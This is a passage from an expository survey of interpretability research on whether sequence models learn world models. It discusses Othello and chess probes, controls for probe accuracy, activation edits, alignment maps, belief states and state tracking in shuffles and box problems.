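Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board after all, using the same network and changing only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe's accuracy peaked at 75.0% with the old labels and reached 99.6% with the new ones.

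Some simple algebra shows why the choice of labels can matter so much. Suppose one number in the stream, m, is +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and another, t, is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" must give a score am + bt + c that is positive when m and t are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. The two positive scores add up to 2c, but so do the two negative scores. Since 2c can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe of m and t can work. A small nonlinear probe can combine the two signs, which is probably what Li and colleagues' probe did.

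The original error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of the squares in the data held discs, so a linear probe that identified every empty square but assigned colours at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probes on the two trained networks were wrong 23.6% and 20.4% of the time.

Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. A failed probe therefore rules out only one combination of labels and probe type. A researcher who had tried only a linear probe for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't track the colours. Functional tests avoid this problem because both sets of labels group the same move sequences into the same states.

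The new labels also suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) read only that player's earlier moves, while others read only the opponent's. The network itself therefore seems to use the distinction between mine and yours in its computation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also found support for a learned board.

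### What else can produce a high score

Some of the state may be easy to read from the input. In Othello, a square outside the central four is occupied if and only if someone has played on it, so emptiness is a linear function of the moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention. More than half of the squares in the data are empty, so a large part of any whole-board score comes from detecting empty squares, which fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "learned" condition.

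A disc's colour is harder to infer from the moves, but a disc that has never flipped still belongs to whoever placed it. The right control is an equally simple read-out trained on the moves themselves. As a related hint, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even on a one-layer Othello network. In the eight-layer network, the probe was already about 91% accurate at the earliest layer that Nanda and colleagues tested. The later layers raised its accuracy to 99.6%, a much smaller gain than the one from random guessing to 91%.

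Another common control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Random weights scramble the moves but preserve a lot of information about them, which is why Li and colleagues' probes had error rates of about 26% on an untrained network, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". Training the network reduced the probes' error rate to 1.7%. In Nanda and colleagues' version of this control, the probe was right about only 37% of squares at best. Always answering "empty" should beat that, so the baseline probably wasn't working properly, and its low score makes the trained network's result look more dramatic than it is.

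Imbalanced labels can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, read as plain text one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, played legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level. A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, choosing among 13 possibilities (six kinds of piece for each side, or blank).

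On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was 74.7% accurate. Even a poor probe can have high accuracy, because at least half of a chess board is always empty. Karvonen therefore also reported an F1 score for each kind of piece, which is high only if the probe finds most of those pieces and raises few false alarms. For the bishops of the player about to move, the score was 0.998 with the trained network and 0.475 with the untrained one.

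Karvonen ran into the same problem with player skill. A chess player's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, does not appear in the list of moves. A probe on the trained network estimated it with an average error of 150 points, but the error on an untrained network was only 215 points, because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a guess in the middle of that range was usually close. Karvonen therefore switched to distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The difference between the networks was then much clearer, with the probe 90.5% accurate on the trained network and 69.3% accurate on an untrained one.

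The remaining worry is that a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which tag goes with which word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

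| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was as accurate as the linear one, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher only because the probe can more easily identify the word from that layer.

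A control task has to preserve whatever shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from the step-by-step reasoning of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, would work when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

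Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random tags, which implies that it should learn them equally well from any set of activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption. Activations may differ in how easily a probe can tell words apart, so a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful.

### Changing the board

A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that the state is decodable. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the encoded state and watch the output. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a line, B2, C2 and D2, are mine, yours and empty. Playing on D2 is legal because it traps the disc on C2. If C2 becomes mine, that reason disappears. The experiment goes as follows:

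1. Run the network on a partial game.
2. Use an ordinary program to list the legal moves on a board that differs from the true one only at C2.
3. Partway through the computation, move the activations away from the probe's code for "C2 is yours" and towards its code for "C2 is mine".
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board.
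5. Compare these moves with the program's list.

With a linear probe, the third step is simple. The probe's weights for "C2 is mine" form a vector p, and Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of it to the stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

A nonlinear probe has no single vector for each label. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations in many small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated this at five consecutive layers, because later layers can get information about the original moves again through attention. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored a disc's old colour, and the change lasted only after further edits.

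The researchers counted each legal move missing from the network's list, and each illegal move on it, as an error. The table gives the average number of errors for each board in Nanda and colleagues' comparison.

| Change | No edit | Gradual edit with nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists have N moves, so each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. An average of 0.10 errors per board therefore means that at most one board in twenty had a wrong move.

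These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because editing the decodable board would not have changed the predictions if the later layers did not use it. Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 games to produce boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained these boards, so the network must apply rules to the edited squares, though these could be many local rules rather than one general procedure.

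A network that passes these tests may not use the whole board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the correct board first became readable with the layer at which the correct legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may combine the board with simpler methods that work when few empty squares are left.

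The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which is information about a transition that most probes don't look for. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" vector for one of those discs, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information also affects the predictions. But its role is unclear, because an eight-layer network can't work out the board by applying up to 60 moves one after another.

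### Changing a chess position and a player's skill

Karvonen edited chess positions in a similar way. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were moves of the missing piece.

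Part of that improvement could have occurred even if the network still treated the square as occupied, because an edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would also raise the share of legal moves. Better evidence is a move that becomes legal only once the piece is gone, such as a queen moving to the square where the piece stood. After the edit, 92.0% of moves were legal on the new board but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece removed, which suggests that the network treated the square as empty.

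The edits were also imprecise. Deleting one pawn made the other pawns harder to read from the activations. The success rate depended heavily on which layer was edited. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller, eight-layer network, it was 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. This pattern makes sense if the network works out the position in the middle layers and has mostly used it by the end.

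Karvonen also changed how well the network played by using a vector for player skill. The vector was the average of the activations from 2,000 games between strong players minus the average from 2,000 games between weak players. Adding it to the network raised the network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%.

The improvement was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. The network seems to have been predicting the bad moves that weak players would make, and the added vector seems to have partly reversed this.

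The championship Othello network may have failed the compression test, one of the functional tests, partly because its predictions depended on the players' skill as well as the board. Karvonen's network makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the Othello network's low score it accounts for.

### Edits that create an effect

An edit can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses the state it seems to encode. In the earlier parity example, the network took its answers from a stored table and also kept a running bit that was not connected to the output. Flipping only that bit left the output unchanged, which showed that the bit was unused. But an edit meant to flip the bit may also change something else in the network, and that other change could produce the predicted output.

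Suppose two of the network's activations matter here. The first holds the bit, +1 for odd and −1 for even, and nothing reads it. The second is 0 for every ordinary input, but a positive value would push the answer towards "odd" and a negative one towards "even". An odd string A then has activations (1, 0) and an even string B has (−1, 0). A researcher looks for a direction v such that copying A's value along v into B changes B's answer. The formula for the edit is:

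B′ = B + (v·A − v·B)v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the two values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the edit adds (1, 1) and B becomes (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, so the answer switches to "odd". The edit worked only because it turned a difference in the unused activation into a change in the second, but the result looks the same as if the network used the bit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this second route a dormant pathway. They looked for such cases in GPT-2 using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". They found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research indicated that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

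Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method that Makelov et al. used, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the rest still has most of the effect. They apply it to a toy network with three hidden units, where the third unit carries the input to the output and is therefore the correct explanation. When the input changes from 1 to 5, editing the whole unit changes the output to 5, but editing only the remaining part changes it to 1.8, so the test classifies the correct explanation as an illusion.

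Wu and colleagues add that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The edits in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original problems. They also think a dormant pathway is real, not an illusion. Even if they are right, a pathway that no ordinary input activates can't explain how the network makes its usual predictions, so it doesn't help show whether the network has a world model.

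The Othello and chess edits are less vulnerable to this problem. They changed the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely. Their directions also came from probes trained only to read the board, whereas the GPT-2 directions were found by searching for ones that change the output. It is very unlikely that the directions for dozens of squares would all activate the right dormant pathways by chance.

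### How much freedom to give the translation

Many intervention studies use an alignment map, which translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. The researcher changes a variable, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the network's output is what the algorithm would give after the same change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. One key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

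The problem is the same as with a powerful probe. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output itself and set the activations to produce it. The algorithm is then in the map, not the network. Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. On a task like the one with Mary and John, they matched an algorithm to language models with random weights and got the predicted answer after 100% of edits, although those models couldn't do the task at all.

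Their paper also contains the best replies. A map that worked perfectly on familiar names failed on sentences with names absent from the map's training data, so testing on new cases exposes some of the false matches. Linear maps did much better on trained models than on untrained ones, and their success roughly tracked the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it encodes nonlinearly, though researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks.

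Even linear maps can give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found one for the language model Pythia-1b that apparently made a verb's number depend on the subject's gender. Swapping "man" for "woman" in the encoded sentence made the model favour "are" over "is". English has no such rule, and there is no evidence that the model follows one. The map had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Unlike a dormant pathway, both directions may be active in ordinary use, but for different purposes.

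Their second example is harder to dismiss because the supposed variable is plausible. People carry a one from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64. The researchers found a linear map for Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to contain this carry, since changing the carry value made the model answer 81 instead of 91. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions, but it does show that researchers should follow a successful edit with a removal test. They can also check whether the direction that separates the inputs is the one that changes the output, and here the two directions were at right angles.

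A further objection is that several explanations may fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, that several algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different sets of activations. They suggest validating an explanation against several complementary criteria. The problem arises even in Wu and colleagues' toy network, which effectively computes x − x + x, so there are two ways to say which x it copies.

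Two explanations of an Othello network can disagree about how it computes the board without undermining the conclusion that its predictions depend on the board, unless one of them works without any board. Méloux and colleagues' results show the risk of testing only the explanation one already favours, but they come from tiny networks in which many explanations are about equally simple. An explanation of an Othello network that predicts the effect of editing any square on the board has to pass many more tests.

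### When the moves don't reveal the state

The list of moves in Othello determines the board exactly. In many other worlds, the observations leave some doubt about the state. The best a predictor can do is then to keep a probability for each possible state, known as its belief state. After each new token x, the probabilities change according to Bayes' rule:

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i)

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that a world in state i produces token x and moves to state j. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

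Suppose the taxi on the four-corner street starts at an unknown corner and chooses at random among the legal moves. Seeing it drive east rules out some corners and makes others more likely:

| Moves seen | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Corner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| E | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| E E | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| E E E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one move, corner 2 is the most likely because a taxi at corner 1 has to go east, while a taxi at corner 2 or 3 goes east only half the time. The probe's target here should therefore be the whole row of probabilities rather than a single corner.

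*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this with transformers trained on artificial random processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its tokens never reveal for certain which one it is in. An observer can only assign each state a probability, and the three probabilities, which add up to 1, can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point in one of a few ways, and repeating these moves produces a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. The researchers calculated this pattern from the process itself, then found a linear projection of the final residual stream in which the activations formed nearly the same pattern.

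The match is impressive because the fractal is an unusual and detailed prediction, and the network was trained only to predict tokens. But it shows only that a probe can decode the probabilities. Showing that the network uses them would require editing them, as in the Othello experiments, and checking whether the network's predictions change as Bayes' rule implies.

To predict moves well, Karvonen's chess network also has to estimate player skill as the game goes on, since the moves never determine a player's rating with certainty. A probe trained only on the position of the pieces would miss that part of the state.

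## Working out which procedure a network runs

Editing the encoded board in the Othello network changes its predicted moves, so the network uses that encoding. But the edit doesn't show how the network worked out the board from the moves. Different procedures can produce the same board state and still fail on different inputs, so some researchers have tried to reconstruct the procedures themselves.

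### Following a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to keep track of three or five shuffled objects. Each input token rearranges the objects, and the model has to output their current order after each one. The researchers used a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the input consists of four swaps. The first swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, the second swaps those in positions 2 and 3, and the last two repeat the first two in the same order. Applying them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The trained networks seem to reach the answer in one of two other ways.

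Some networks combine neighbouring rearrangements before working out any order, as in the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues had shown to be possible. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into CAB, so the network can find the final order without first finding the order after three swaps.

Other networks begin by working out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. An even number can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, so four swaps rule out the other three orders. The network then chooses among the remaining orders by merging, as before. (In the experiments a token could be any rearrangement, and its parity was that of the number of swaps needed to produce it.)

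To tell the procedures apart, Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what linear probes should find at each layer if the network used each of four candidates:

| Procedure | Sequence length at which the order is readable | Parity of the order |
|---|---|---|
| One rearrangement at a time | grows by one step per layer | no earlier than the order |
| Everything at once | full length after a few layers | readable after a few layers |
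| Merging | doubles with each layer | no earlier than the order |
| Parity first, then merging | doubles with each layer | readable after a few layers |

They also used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. During the second run, they replaced the activations at one layer, for every position up to a chosen point, with those from the first run, and checked whether the network gave the first run's answer.

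In the four-swap example, a merging network starts with information about the first swap only at position 1, so restoring that position is enough. After one layer, the final answer depends on the merged pair at position 2, so the researcher has to restore positions 1 and 2. After two layers, position 4 holds the result, and restoring the first three positions has no effect. In longer sequences, the number of positions the researcher has to restore roughly doubles with each layer. If the network applied one rearrangement at a time, that number would grow by only one per layer.

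Each trained network matched either the merging pattern or the parity-first pattern, and the two methods always gave the same result. Patching the parity-first networks at intermediate layers also produced a characteristic error, an answer with the wrong parity. Some attention heads in the early layers of these networks attended mainly to odd rearrangements, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no such heads in the merging networks. They found no evidence that any network applied the rearrangements one at a time, and none seemed to use the procedure that handles them all at once, although such a procedure exists for three objects.

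Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, so testing accuracy at those lengths would not distinguish them. On longer sequences, the accuracy of both fell steeply, but the merging networks generally stayed accurate up to greater lengths. The parity-first networks still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 networks on progressively longer sequences. All five were perfect after training on sequences of 25 rearrangements, but only the two merging networks could already handle sequences of 50.

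The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which procedure a network learned. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the merging and parity-first procedures. Pythia networks tended to learn merging if they had already been trained on text, and parity-first otherwise. The text-trained Pythia networks consistently learned parity-first if the researchers first trained them to predict parity. A procedure found in one network may therefore be absent from another with the same architecture and accuracy.

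Li, Guo and Andreas call these patterns necessary but not sufficient evidence. A network that merges rearrangements should show the merging pattern, but a network running a more complicated procedure might show it too. The parity probe can also fail to detect information that is present, as happened with the Othello colours. In some merging networks, a linear probe could read the complete order but not its parity, even though the order determines the parity.

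### Looking up one box at a time

The shuffling networks were trained to output the state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied ordinary language models on problems in plain English. Each problem lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

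The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B, a model specialized in computer code, using its activations at the final "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box held it, if any, and a local probe predicted only whether it was in the queried box. On objects mentioned in the problem, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations contained information about the queried box, but there was little sign that they encoded the contents of all seven boxes.

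The network might have built up such a picture earlier in the text, so Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers in each operation for the contents of that box so far. These probes found only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they reported were in the box. At the final "the", probes for the queried box found 63% of the objects present, and 57% of those they reported were there. Even these local probes are therefore much less reliable than their 90% accuracy suggests, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box and accuracy also counts correct reports that an object is absent.

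The model might still have worked through the operations in order at the final word, one layer after another. If so, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such pattern and concluded that the model combines the relevant operations in parallel.

CodeLlama is bad at this task, which is one reason for caution. With the prompt used for the probes, it named exactly the right contents in only 5% of problems with one operation on the queried box and 23% of those with two. Leaving out empty boxes, which it handled especially badly, raises these figures to 13% and 29%. An accurate picture of seven boxes would be surprising in a model that usually gets one box wrong. The probes gave similar results for Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 29% and 56% with the same prompt. Its score on one-operation problems rose to 91% with two worked examples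 in the prompt, but the probing experiments didn't use that prompt.

The box problems also give a model less reason to compute intermediate states than the shuffles do. "Put the watch into Box 1" determines where the watch is regardless of earlier operations, so the model could find the latest operation that mentions each object and ignore the rest. This resembles overwriting a variable in the hierarchy from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, while a shuffle requires variables to exchange values. Tang and colleagues similarly suspect that naming the objects in each operation discourages step-by-step tracking.

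A model doesn't always update its representation of a situation, even when the text explicitly describes a swap. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models problems in which two of three boxes swap contents. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock. When asked about Box R after the swap, the models seem to redirect the question to Box S and retrieve the sock from the original description. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the problems, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. These problems require only one redirection, even in a version with an additional irrelevant swap. A long series of swaps would require something more like the merging procedure.

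A transformer that works out a box's contents only when asked can still answer correctly about every box, because it can look back at the whole text. It never has to represent all the boxes at once. But it does need the right rule for combining the operations, and CodeLlama's rule for removals was faulty.

### An object removed from every box

To see how CodeLlama handles a removal, Tang and colleagues compared the scores it gave to possible answers with and without the removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object dropped in the ranking even when the question was about a different box.

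They then trained probes to read whether each object was absent from a given box, present in it or removed from it. Within a removal sentence, the probes could read "removed" at both the object's name and the box number, and did so more accurately at the box number. When they erased this information at the object's name in an early layer, the model often named the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to rely on a "remove tag" attached to the object alone, which suppresses that object as an answer for every box.

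The standard version of the task can't expose this fault. Each object occurs only once, so removing it everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from its own box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 problems for each of three situations in which the results should differ:

- In the first test, the text asks for an object to be removed from a box that doesn't contain it. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain the hat.
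- The second test puts objects with the same name in two boxes. After someone removes the pill from Box 0, the pill in Box 3 should remain.
- In the third test, someone removes an object and then puts it back. A peach removed from Box 1 and put into Box 0 should be in Box 0.

The failure rate in the table is the share of problems in which the model wrongly left the object out. For the repair, the researchers erased the remove tag in the failed problems at whichever single layer worked best.

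| Test | CodeLlama-13B failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The researchers derived these tests from the mechanism, and the original benchmark contained no such cases, so the tests are real predictions. CodeLlama failed all three, as expected. The larger model often failed the first two but almost never the third, even though Tang and colleagues had found the same kind of tag in it. (Its 1% failure rate on the third test is about three problems, so the repair rate for that test means little.) A faulty mechanism can therefore be present without causing every expected failure.

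The failure rates alone are weaker evidence than they seem. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a reader might reasonably assume that the writer had the wrong box number. CodeLlama also often omits objects when nothing has been removed, and it named only about two thirds of the correct objects in problems with a single "put" operation. The repair is better evidence because erasing the tag brought back the missing object in most of the failures on the first two tests. It worked less well when an object had been put back, probably because the model also has to recognize which operation came last.

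### Othello as local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that the Othello network probably uses a large collection of local rules both to compute the board state and to get from it to legal moves. They could not rule out that the network also has a more general procedure.

One rule concerns four neighbouring squares in a row, A4 to D4. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the encoded board towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4. A neuron in the first layer suppresses this second-layer neuron if nobody has played on B4. The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have captured the discs next to it. But it doesn't depend on who owns those discs. Suppose B4, C4 and D4 are mine, E4 is empty, and my opponent's move to A4 captured discs in another direction. Nothing in the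 row should flip, but the rule still pushes all three squares towards "yours". Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct such mistakes.

The rules for choosing moves are much closer to the real rules. For example, a move to G1 is legal if G1 is empty, F1 holds an opponent's piece and E1 holds one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns across the board. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly. In three of the later layers, neurons of this kind covered about 75% of the patterns.

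Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. When the researchers replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees throughout whole layers, the network's legal-move accuracy stayed high. Removing the same neurons instead made it drop sharply.

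They also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that detect it. They then compared boards with that pattern to boards where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the chosen pattern and in 8% with a different pattern. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in the other 66% of cases with the chosen pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

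Some of those ways may not involve local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes attention layers that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. Maar also proposed and disproved a theory of how the MLPs compute flips, and took this as mild evidence that individual neurons do not carry out interpretable rules.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell treats the local rules as evidence against an abstract world model. She compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the many circles that ancient astronomers added to their models to predict the planets' positions. Rules tied to particular squares would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board, but a person who understands Othello could adapt easily.

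This is a fair objection to calling the network's knowledge abstract, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a model of the eight-by-eight board. The rule for G1 is Othello's own rule applied to one place, and a complete list of such patterns would be equivalent to the general rule. It also takes the board as its input. If the network goes from moves to a board and from the board to legal moves, the second step is a use of the world model, even if thousands of neurons share the work. (The ten-by-ten test isn't possible without retraining anyway, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares.)

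A more general procedure may also be hard to fit into a transformer. A program that flips discs would normally start from the board after the previous move. But the network doesn't finish computing that board until a late layer, and the earlier layers at the next move can't use it. Readers discussing Lin and colleagues' findings made this point, and one thought it plausible that the collection of rules is close to the best solution the architecture allows.

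The rules for computing the board are harder to defend, because they produce errors that other rules correct. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for such cases by treating an approximate match to their definition as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. The errors may also become more common as the game goes on. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This would be expected if the local rules are less accurate on boards where many discs have flipped, but Cao and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular rules.

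### Keeping the state in written text

A transformer can use chain-of-thought reasoning to write down the current state, read it back and compute the next one, so it does not have to fit the whole computation into its layers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to do this with rearrangements of five objects, using a version of the problem with 60 possible states. The network first reads all the rearrangements and then writes the state after each one.

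With the written steps, the network was almost perfect on sequences too long for an ordinary transformer of the same size. It also succeeded on mixtures of all kinds of rearrangement after training on sequences that used only some kinds, which is evidence against a shortcut based on patterns in the input.

Patching showed that each new state depends mainly on the last state the network wrote and the next rearrangement. There are 3,600 pairs of the two, and 60 pairs lead to each state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the last layer's MLP neurons to one state each, because each of these neurons responded mainly to pairs that lead to its state. Two inputs activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons if they led to different states. The researchers call these two measures compression and distinction. They compare which neurons activate,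 while the scores of Vafa and colleagues compare the continuations a network allows.

Part of the state is written in the text, so researchers can change it without editing activations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an earlier written state with a false one, the network still predicted the next state almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when they replaced the most recent one. A network that applies each rearrangement to the last written state should fail this way, because in this problem the same rearrangement never turns two different states into the same one. After further training on sequences with false states, accuracy rose to 89.6%. A probe could then read the true previous state from the activations even though the text was wrong, so the network may have learned to keep a second copy there.

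A probe alone could therefore be misleading about a model that reasons in writing, because the model may not need to store the state in its activations between steps. Editing the text intervenes on the state but requires access only to inputs and outputs, so even a purely functional test could use it.

Finding an automaton in the neurons did not guarantee that the network would work on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the network on sequences of up to 20 rearrangements. It got 99% of sequences completely right at length 20, 87% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. A recurrent network got every sequence right at all of these lengths. The rule for getting from one state to the next doesn't depend on length, so the transformer may have failed because it had trouble finding the right rearrangement in a longer input.

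### How much the reconstructions explain

Of the endless ways to vary a problem about boxes, the remove tag led Tang and colleagues to three that were likely to cause failures. Anyone could have written these three tests without looking inside a model, and running them requires only text, but the tag showed which variations were worth trying. Similarly, once a researcher has identified a shuffling network as parity-first, they can reasonably expect that on slightly longer sequences it will often give a wrong order with the right parity.

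This kind of evidence takes a lot of work to produce. Explaining the single Othello rule for A4 took a separate ten-page note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, and the note offers only a hypothesis that many similar circuits produce the whole board. Singh and colleagues' automated search is faster, but it relied on a complete description of the board and on rules short enough for a small decision tree. Researchers have no comparable list of features for ordinary text.

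Even the successful explanations are incomplete. Tang and colleagues know where the remove tag is and what happens when they erase it, but not how the later layers use it. They tested whether the tag conveys the object's position in the text, as the mechanism for adding objects does. In that test, replacing the activations for the whole removal sentence changed the answer as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

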